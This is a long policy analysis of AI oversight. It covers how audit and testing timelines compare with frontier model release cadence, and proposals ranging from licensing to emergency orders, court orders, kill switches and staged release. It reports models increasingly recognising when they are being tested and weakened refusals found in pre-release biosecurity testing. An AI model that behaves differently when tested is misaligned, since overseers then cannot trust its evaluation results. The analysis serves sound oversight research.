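The damage political control does depends on the overseer's powers. An auditor's influence comes mostly from what it publishes, so an order to stop publishing removes nearly all of it. CAISI's staff still test models, but outsiders can no longer use the results to put pressure on a developer. An overseer with a veto could obey the same order and still refuse an unsafe release.

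But whoever controls an overseer with a veto can use that veto for their own purposes. A president could tell the overseer to approve a friendly company's model, or to hold back a rival's until the company changed its politics. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies already "faces few clear limits". Many critics suspected that Anthropic lost Fable for nineteen days because of its dispute with the Pentagon. That suspicion would have been easier to test if an independent agency had made the decision and published its reasons.

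### Which of these pressures come from the veto

A veto exposes the overseer to blame for needless delay. Developers cannot blame a retrospective auditor for holding up a launch, because the launch has already happened. The veto also creates most of the deadline pressure. An auditor who finishes late may annoy the legislature, but does not keep customers waiting.

Also, only an overseer that approves releases has approvals to defend. Using a separate investigator removes most of that problem and keeps the veto. The DC-10 case shows why the investigator's findings should not go only to the body that gave the approval.

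Dependence on the developer affects overseers with and without a veto. Boeing's employees felt pressure while working for the FAA, which has a veto, and METR, which has none, needs access from OpenAI. But a company gains more from influencing an overseer, or concealing problems from it, when the overseer can stop its product than when it can only write about it. Boeing's deception of the FAA is the clearest example of such concealment.

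Any overseer that can embarrass someone powerful risks being dismissed or silenced. Withholding a veto would not have protected Burns or the inspectors general. A fixed term of office, a budget that doesn't depend on the people under review and a legal right to publish would help both auditors and veto-holders. The inspectors general already had a right to publish and rules on their removal, so these protections also need a remedy that a court is willing to order.

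## What happens when audits are slower than releases?

An overseer with a secure job and a right to publish can still finish its report too late. If an audit takes longer than the time between releases, the findings describe a model that the developer has already changed or replaced.

### How quickly OpenAI replaces its models

OpenAI released new language models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to its own list of releases. The table also includes the models that came before them and GPT-6.2, released in November.

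| Release | Date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 |

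Releases up to GPT-6 Astra came an average of 53 days apart, so an annual audit at that pace would span about seven releases. Including the later models lowers the average to 38 days, and a year would span nine or ten releases. The government was partly responsible for the longest gap, since OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for a limited preview thirteen days before the public launch.

An overseer who reviewed only the largest models would have more time between releases, since 75 days separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but would miss models that are nearly as capable. Twenty-six days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and computer use at a fifth of Astra's price. A criminal on a fixed budget may find a slightly weaker model more useful if it can do five times as much work.

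June's executive order provides for reviews of up to 30 days. A 30-day review would take longer than the 28-day gap between releases in March and all four gaps since Astra. It need not delay any release if there are enough staff to review several models at once. If a 30-day review had ended on each launch day, reviews of three OpenAI releases would have overlapped at the start of September. The same reviewers would also have had other developers' models to examine.

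### How long public audits take

GAO typically takes about three months to design an audit, according to its *Reports & Testimonies*. After collecting the evidence, GAO sends a draft to the audited agency and usually publishes the report about 14 days after receiving comments. GAO says it usually gives the Defense Department 30 days to comment. For a Defense Department audit, those steps add up to about four and a half months, not counting evidence collection.

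Agencies can delay an audit report further by commenting on it late. GAO (2023) found that the Defense Department took 34 days on average to comment and missed the deadline for 21 of 42 reports. In one case the department asked for several extensions and missed the new deadlines too, so GAO published without its comments. An AI developer could delay a critical report past its next launch in the same way, unless the auditor was willing to publish without a reply.

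Inspectors general can be slower still. GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general completed 79 of 102 audits within a year in fiscal 2017, but only 7 of 67 in fiscal 2020. More than half of the 2020 audits took over 18 months, enough time for about ten releases at OpenAI's pace up to Astra. GAO criticised the office for not trying to find out why its audits had slowed.

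Much of an audit's length can be waiting time. In fiscal 2016, audits of defence contractors' costs took an average of 885 days from the day the contractor filed an adequate claim, but the audit work itself took 138 days. Audits started late mainly because too few staff were available, according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Report Reveals That DCAA's Audit Backlog Continues* (2017). More auditors could therefore remove most of the delay without rushing the work. Even 138 days, however, would span two average gaps between OpenAI's releases.

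Setting a legal deadline may not be enough. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at five investigations into inspectors general, which by law should take 150 days, and found that they took between 427 and 1,246 days. Misconduct investigations differ from audits, but GAO did meet its own 100-day limit for bid protests, which usually keep a contract on hold until it rules. A retrospective audit doesn't hold up a release, so there may be less pressure to finish it on time.

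### Annual audits in state law

Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The laws share the same basic template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Illinois, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. They must also publish a transparency report before deploying a "new or substantially modified" frontier model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

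The transparency reports can keep up with releases because developers write them, but independent audits are slower. Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit, which must happen every year. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

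The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). By then, more than thirteen months will have passed since the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI keeps releasing a new Astra every 75 days, it will have released five more before audits are required.

### Reports on models that have changed or gone

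In the invented case from earlier, Larkfield launched Heron to the public in week 11. Suppose an auditor started work that day and took only the four and a half months that GAO needs to design an audit, get comments and publish. The report would come out in about week 30. At OpenAI's average pace, Larkfield would have launched two newer models by then, and it could respond to the report's criticisms by saying that its customers now use a newer model.

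That answer might be fair. If Larkfield has rebuilt its safeguards, the auditor may be recommending changes to a filter that no longer exists. But if Larkfield trained the newer models in the same way, they may well have the same flaw. An auditor could check by repeating the crucial test on the current model before publishing, which is much quicker than starting a new audit. If Larkfield has published Heron's weights, the finding stays relevant as long as people run copies of them.

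Testing before launch avoids this delay, but the developer may still be changing the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such test. SecureBio, which checks AI models for biological dangers, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

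In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. It ran this test on an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse. The model refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

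Every version with the full public safeguards also refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help even if nobody had noticed. But SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second barrier, because people can get around filters and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

In this case the change between the first test and the release was an improvement, and SecureBio could confirm this because it had a week with the new version. If OpenAI had made the change on 16 November, no outsider could have checked it before launch. The first test's scores for biological knowledge should still have applied, since all the versions had the same underlying model, but its refusal results were out of date within eleven days.

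### Less time to test

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days with OpenAI's new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. In 2024 OpenAI denied cutting corners, and in 2025 it said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened its tests.

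The limited evidence for later models is somewhat better. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but two testers are too few to show what is typical. SecureBio could also work quickly because it already had tests that it had run on earlier models. If a model develops a new kind of dangerous ability, testers have to notice it and then design a test for it, which probably takes months.

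A developer that is short of time may rely on an older model's results instead. This is sensible if the two models are alike. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra were alike by some of SecureBio's measures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. With all biological safeguards removed, it scored 69.8% at evading DNA checks, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

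A reviewer with only those figures might reasonably have accepted GPT-6 Astra's safety results for the new model as well. But the early version's refusals had almost disappeared. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. After seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", OpenAI had to adjust which high-risk requests the two GPT-6.2 models would refuse. An older model's results can therefore be a fair guide to its successor's capabilities but a poor guide to which requests it will refuse. The temptation to reuse results is probably strongest for models like GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes as trained with "similar methods" to Astra.

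The public usually sees the test results too late to object to a release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on launch day, and SecureBio published its own account fifteen days later.

### Updates too small to review

The Illinois rule on transparency reports covers "substantially modified" models. The developer is the first to decide whether a change is substantial, because it knows about the change before anyone else. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the model's manner much more than its abilities, so a developer could easily have classed it as minor.

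Small updates can also add up. Suppose a rule requires a review whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by more than 10%. A developer could make six updates that each raise the score by 4%, and none would need a review, even though the final score would be about 27% higher than the original. The rule would work better if the developer had to compare each update with the last version an overseer examined. The third update would then trigger a review, because the total increase would have reached 12%.

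Lowering the threshold until it catches every change would make repairs wait for review, leaving users exposed to flaws for longer. Many small changes are repairs, such as the filter that Larkfield added to Heron. A regulator could approve some kinds of change in advance, but it would have to predict which kinds are harmless.

### Auditing the company instead of each model

An auditor can check how a company makes its decisions instead of auditing each model. Illinois takes this approach. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, auditors must evaluate whether a developer is following its own safety framework, whether its internal controls are working and whether there are material gaps. The findings can stay useful after the developer has replaced every model it had when the audit began.

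Auditors would still have to look at some releases to see whether staff followed the rules. If a developer makes seven releases in a year and skips a required test on one of them, an auditor who picks two releases at random has a 29% chance of finding the lapse. If the developer skipped the test on three of the seven, the chance of finding at least one lapse rises to 71%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch repeated lapses but miss a single one, which could be enough to cause harm if the model is dangerous. With only seven releases, an auditor could check the records of all of them.

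As under the White House Accord, a good report would not mean that the models are safe, and in Illinois the developer also writes the standard. Auditors told to look for "material gaps" might feel free to criticise the framework itself, or they might look only for gaps between the framework and what staff do. The first few audits will probably settle which reading they follow.

Frameworks change quickly too. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was rewriting its own in August. An auditor examining a year's releases could have to judge them against two or three versions of the rules. That is manageable if the company keeps the old versions and records which one applied to each model.

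### Reporting on a schedule

Another way to separate oversight from launches is to have the developer report at fixed intervals. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for risk reports every three to six months. At OpenAI's average pace, six months would include about three releases.

A scheduled report has some advantages over a separate report for each model. No launch depends on it, so its writers are under less pressure to finish by a particular day. It can cover models that only staff use. It also covers small updates if it describes every model in use on its due date.

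The main weakness of periodic reports is that a model released just after one may wait months for the next. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to explain how any significantly more capable model it releases changes the analysis in the last report. However, that explanation comes from the company that wants to release the model.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. A six-week period would include a quarterly due date a little under half the time. Otherwise, the state would receive the summary only after the public knew about the model.

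Reports can also be delayed after they are finished. Once an inspector general completes a semiannual report, the head of the agency has 30 days to send it to Congress and another 60 days to make it public, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The inspector general has a month to write it, so the public may not see it until about four months after the period it covers. A rule for AI developers could avoid this delay by requiring them to publish the report on the day it goes to the regulator.

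### Quick warnings and automated tests

Public auditors have faster ways to share what they know. GAO gives members of Congress informal help, such as analysing public data or reviewing a draft law, usually in less than five days. It gave this help about 1,100 times in fiscal 2024 (GAO, 2025). At any point during an audit, the members who requested it can ask for a briefing on preliminary findings. Inspectors general can issue a management alert, a short warning about a serious problem that should not wait for the full report.

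The Education Department's inspector general completed 92% of its audits, inspections and "flash reviews" by the agreed dates in fiscal 2025, above its target of 75%, according to its *Performance Results Report for FY 2025* (2026). This is a good record of punctuality but weak evidence of speed, because an audit that takes two years is on time if everyone agreed to two years.

SecureBio's preliminary findings worked like a management alert. They reached OpenAI four days after testing began and included the most important discovery. The final report followed two weeks later. But a fall in refusals from 100% to 2.1% is easy to spot, and OpenAI was willing to act on the early findings. A private alert puts little pressure on a developer that is unwilling to act.

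Quick audits are also more likely to contain mistakes. The slow stages of a GAO audit include checks by lawyers, specialists in research methods and supervisors, and give the audited agency a chance to correct errors. But some delays don't improve quality. The Homeland Security inspector general's office was slow and still had to retract several reports because they did not meet professional standards.

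Automated tests can run on every version of a model, including small updates. Such testing would have caught Larkfield's mistake with Heron. Automated tests are also much better than people at finding rare problems. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 1,000, testers need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. At ten minutes each, that would take a person 500 hours. A computer can run them in a small fraction of that time, but someone must first specify what to look for.

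OpenAI's lack of a test for flattery in GPT-4o showed why that condition matters. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects OpenAI's tests of model behaviour to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores on them as a sign that the company is losing ground. The scores could be accurate, but a developer that reruns the same tests every few weeks will find it hard to tell a safer model from one that is better at recognising the tests.

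One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast bad behaviour by simulating how the company's staff use Codex, its coding tool. Realistic tasks should make a test harder for the model to recognise, but these tasks come from OpenAI employees, and criminals will ask for different things.

### What a slow audit can still do

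Some problems are visible only over several years. GAO compared audits from four fiscal years and found how much the Homeland Security inspector general had slowed down. With two years of records, an auditor of an AI company could check whether testing periods were shrinking, whether the company kept making exceptions to the same rule, and whether its predictions about each model matched what happened after release. Evaluators who see one model for three weeks have little chance of noticing such patterns.

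The comparison led to changes. GAO made 21 recommendations to the inspector general's office in June 2021, and the office agreed with all of them. By August it had set target times for its audits, and by March 2022 it had a working system for tracking them. GAO now counts twelve of the 21 as fully carried out, including all three about how long the work takes. A nine-month delay is acceptable for this reform because the office was still doing the same sort of work when the reform took effect. It would also be acceptable for many reforms inside an AI company, such as a rule that staff must test the final version of a model.

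Retrospective audits also seem to be worth their cost. Federal inspectors general issued 1,999 audit, inspection and evaluation reports in fiscal 2025 and identified about $65.6 billion in potential savings, or roughly $17 for every dollar Congress gave them, according to the *Annual Report to the President and Congress* from CIGIE, the inspectors general's own council. Agencies will not achieve all of those savings, but a tenth of them would more than cover the cost.

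An audit can also establish responsibility long after the event. In 2009 the Education Department's inspector general found that the student lender Sallie Mae had received about $22.3 million in government overpayments. Navient, Sallie Mae's successor, agreed to pay $15 million to settle the dispute in fiscal 2025. The finding still led to repayment sixteen years later, although the government recovered only about two thirds of the money.

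For AI, this depends on the developer keeping the test results and safety files of models it no longer offers. Illinois has rules on keeping audit records, but it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For any company large enough to need an audit, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits from victims who used an audit as evidence could cost the company far more.

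## Which powers lie between an audit and a full veto?

An early warning like SecureBio's can reach a developer within days, but the developer can still launch the model. A veto prevents that but also delays harmless releases. Members of Congress, AI companies and researchers have proposed several powers in between. Some would let an official or a judge pause a model in an emergency, and others would set the conditions for release before anyone sees the test results.

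Four questions help to compare these designs: whether the overseer can act before harm becomes irreversible, who has to prove what, whether the process keeps pace with new releases, and whether the overseer stays independent.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, is testing its next model, Egret. It plans to launch Egret on day 30 and publish the weights on day 41. On day 20 an outside evaluator finds that Egret broke into a simulated water company's control system in 3 of 40 attempts. Real systems may be harder to attack, and the evaluator puts the chance that Egret could do serious damage at about one in ten. The tests that would settle this will take until day 45, four days after the planned publication of the weights.

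| Design | Can it act before irreversible harm? | Who has to prove what? | Does it keep pace with releases? | What threatens its independence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every model | Yes, even before training | The developer must show that the model is safe | Only with many staff and fast reviews | The regulator must later defend its approvals |
| Emergency order with a time limit | Yes, if someone raises the alarm in time | The government must show an imminent danger | Yes, because it affects few models | A cabinet member decides |
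| Court order | Yes, if the judge rules in time | The government must convince a judge | Yes, because it affects few models | The government chooses which cases to bring |
| Shutdown after an incident | Not before the first incident | The government must point to an incident | Yes, because it affects few models | A cabinet department decides |
| Staged release with fixed limits | Yes, for dangers that testers can measure | The developer must show that results are within the limits | Yes, if the stages are short | The developer may be able to rewrite the limits |
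| Changes approved in advance | Only for changes someone foresaw | The developer must show that a change fits the plan | Very well | The regulator must later defend the plan |
| Embedded evaluator | It can warn early but cannot stop a release | The evaluator must persuade the developer | Very well | The developer controls access |

### Licensing every frontier model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that more than 100 people died, even though the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect the medicine. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

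*Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for AI, based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. It would cover any model that a developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computation. To get the regulator's permission to start training, the developer would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would grow and show that it had put the agreed security measures in place. During training, the developer and regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would then run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its release and the safety measures the developer must maintain afterwards.

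This system would do best on the first test because it starts before the model exists. It would also put the burden of proof on the developer, so Larkfield could not launch Egret on day 30, when it could not yet show that the model was safe. If the danger turned out to be real, the public would never get Egret. If it was a false alarm, which the evaluator estimates is nine times as likely, users would wait at least 15 extra days.

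*Certified Safe* names five problems with its own scheme:

- A company might use a model internally without permission.
- The regulator would need a list of requirements specific enough to test and complete enough to show that a model is ready for release.
- Someone would have to design reliable experiments for each requirement.
- A threshold based on computation might catch models that are safe.
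- Reviews could slow down American developers.

The second and third problems are the most serious. Aircraft engineers know roughly what a safe wing must withstand, but nobody knows the equivalent for a general-purpose AI model. The proposal itself urged developers and agencies in 2024 to improve their tests before any licensing began. Tests have improved since then, but the models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested.

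Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell thought a simple copy of drug approval would fit frontier AI poorly (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024). The product is hard to define because developers keep changing it and other companies build on it. Some of the harms are too uncertain to be given sensible probabilities, and they can spread far beyond the model's users. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out licensing, but thought governments should first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

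Licensing would also struggle to keep up with releases. If a regulator took ten months to review an OpenAI model, the FDA's usual target in 2008, then by the end of the review the company would be ready to launch about the eighth model after it. Nobody is proposing a ten-month wait, but even a short review needs enough expert staff to assess several models at once. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so licensing might protect the companies it is meant to control.

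Two bills, H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate, go further than licensing. They would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, the House bill would bar developers from releasing new systems and from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems. That could stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a flaw. The pause would also last longer if the government hired slowly, and an administration that disliked the new department could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

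### An emergency order with a time limit

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill for licensed private auditors that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would let developers release models without approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

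A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons help that people could not get from public sources, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" means present or impending.

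This definition would help the government with Egret, because the Secretary would have to show only that a serious risk of an attack existed or was about to arise, not that an attack was likely. A one-in-ten chance of an attack on a water supply could well be enough, although Larkfield's lawyers would point out that the bill gives no figure for a "material" risk.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. Normally Larkfield would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent, but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect as soon as Larkfield received it and last at most 45 days.

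Larkfield would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in the US procurement rules for suspending contractors, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read it the same way, the government's burden of proof would not be very heavy.

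To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons, which the government must publish, though it can remove sensitive details. The order ends after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals, so the restriction could become a long ban, but the government would have to justify it every 90 days. Lutnick's restriction on Fable 5, by contrast, had no end date and no stated reasons.

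In the Egret case, suppose the Secretary issued a provisional order on day 28. The order could last until day 73, although the tests would finish on day 45. If the tests showed that Egret was harmless, Larkfield could apply to have the order lifted and would get an answer by day 59. A false alarm might therefore delay the launch by four weeks, which is worse for users than the 15-day wait under a fast licensing system. However, emergency orders would delay very few models, while licensing would delay every model a little.

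The Secretary could also make the order much narrower. The FRONTIER Act allows restrictions on a single use of a model or a single way of accessing it. Under such an order, Larkfield could offer Egret from day 30 on its own servers, where it could shut the model off, but would have to wait to publish the weights, a step it couldn't reverse. Most users would lose little from the wait.

The bill also deals with rapid releases by extending an order to modified versions of a model, and to later models trained substantially on its weights or outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Larkfield couldn't escape the order by making a small change and calling the result Egret 1.1. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, so an order issued after day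 41 would achieve little.

Even if a provisional order was mistaken, Larkfield could not challenge it in court until a final order replaced it, unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. That could take 45 days, longer than OpenAI's average gap of 38 days between releases. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that standard usually defer heavily to officials.

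The design is weakest on independence. The Secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, would decide whether to issue an order and choose who runs the hearing. The Secretary would also appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and have to consult that official, but could ignore the advice. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, which would help expose an unfair one. A failure to act against a friendly company would be much harder to notice.

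But the bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export law for the same purpose. They could still claim another reason, such as foreign espionage, and a court might then have to decide whether that was the real one.

### Who would tell the Secretary?

Whoever holds an emergency power can use it only if they know about the emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed private auditor, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would assess how well the company manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

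If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The 72 hours would start only when the IVO made that determination, so an IVO that thought there was a one-in-ten chance of danger might wait for the remaining tests. It could then make its referral on day 48, a week after Larkfield had published the weights, and still comply with the law.

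Another rule, which might work better here, would give an IVO seven days to report that new information had invalidated its earlier assurance about a company. An evaluator can more easily say that it no longer vouches for Larkfield's controls than that a catastrophe is imminent. If the evaluator had approved those controls in the spring and withdrew its approval on day 20, the government would know by day 27, three days before the launch.

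Neither report would pause a release, though. A losing bidder's protest to GAO stops a federal contract automatically, but a warning from an IVO would leave the Secretary to decide whether to act. Congress could add a short automatic stay, perhaps ten days, after a referral, so that the weights aren't released just because an official was slow to act. But this would also let a private company stop a launch, and developers would have more reason to hire the most lenient IVO.

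The bill already tries to discourage leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. That exception gives the IVO a good reason to write down every doubt, however minor. The IVO would also be immune from most lawsuits, so the threat of losing its licence would be nearly the only deterrent to leniency. GAO would report each year on whether IVOs were staying independent of the industry.

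### Asking a judge

Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The thresholds for casualties and damage are much the same as in the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk.

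Unlike a cabinet member, a federal judge serves for life, so neither the President nor the developer can easily punish the judge for a decision. Leaving the decision to a judge would also give the company a court hearing before a lasting restriction, instead of making it wait up to 45 days for one. This would have helped Anthropic in June, when it had 90 minutes to respond to the government.

The government would have little time to get a court order against Egret's launch. In other kinds of case, federal judges can issue a temporary order within a day when the evidence is strong. But the evidence against Egret would be 3 successes in 40 simulated attacks, and Larkfield's experts would explain why real systems are harder to attack. The judge, who would probably have no technical background, might refuse to stop the launch, and Larkfield could release Egret on day 30 as planned. The draft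 would therefore work better against a proven danger than an uncertain one.

Anthropic would have to obey this law, so it has an interest in making it hard for the government to stop a model. The new draft is consistent with the company's 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In that letter, Anthropic asked legislators to allow enforcement before any harm had happened only against companies that failed to write or follow a safety plan or lied about it, or when a catastrophic risk was imminent. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the argument for a judge wrong, but legislators should expect a developer to draw the line where it suits the developer.

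Amodei seemed to go further on 30 November 2026. The outline he published that day included independent safety tests and government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It is unclear how this fits with the draft's court requirement.

### Shutting a model down after an incident

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, companies would have to keep the ability to stop or shut down covered systems and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

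The department can use this power only after an incident, so it is a withdrawal power. It could do nothing about Egret on day 20, because nobody had used Egret outside a test. If criminals used the hosted model to attack a real water company on day 35, Larkfield could wait until day 50 to report the attack, nine days after publishing the weights.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill might not have applied to that attack, because it covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

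The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If "system" means a product such as ChatGPT, the bill would probably cover new versions immediately. If it means a particular model, a new one would have no earnings from the previous year, and its developer might replace it before the bill covered it.

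The duty to keep a working off switch could matter more than the power to use it. OpenAI built its 35-second stop command only after two serious incidents. Read literally, this duty could also stop companies from publishing the weights of covered systems, since they couldn't switch off other people's copies. Congress would do better to decide openly whether it wants such a large restriction than to impose it indirectly.

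### Where the bills stand

Congress had not passed any of these bills by the start of December 2026, and any it hasn't passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January must start again.

The FRONTIER Act has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). No hearing appears to have taken place.

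The main dispute is over state laws. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as its targets. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws survive, but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The emergency power could still change.

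The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat from January, wants it passed before this Congress ends. The two bills to pause development are also in committee. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of another bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

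Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill in September and might introduce it within a week. Six days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, who were still working on a framework. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits as a minimum, but did not ask for a licence or a veto.

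Democrats won both chambers in November, but an AI law would still need some Republican support. They will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 House members to override him. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who is campaigning for stronger rules, thinks "kill switches" might attract that much support, though he describes the signs as less clear than for other measures.

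### Releasing in stages, with limits fixed beforehand

Developers can adopt the remaining designs without waiting for Congress. Staged release is the oldest of them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, and looked for misuse before publishing each larger one. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before the last release. However, OpenAI chose the dates and judged the evidence itself, and it had not committed to stopping the next release if it found a particular result.

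A limit set in advance removes some of that freedom. Before testing Egret, Larkfield could announce that it would publish the weights only if the model broke into the simulated water company in at most 1 of 40 attempts. Egret succeeded three times, so the weights would stay private on day 41. Nobody would have to prove that the danger was real, and the managers who wanted the launch could not easily argue that 3 in 40 was good enough.

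The limit should also cover how often Larkfield may repeat the test. A model that really succeeds 7.5% of the time would pass a single test of 40 attempts by luck about 19% of the time. If Larkfield could run the test five times and use the best result, the model would pass about 65% of the time. The company should instead combine all the attempts or run a much larger test that it has described in advance.

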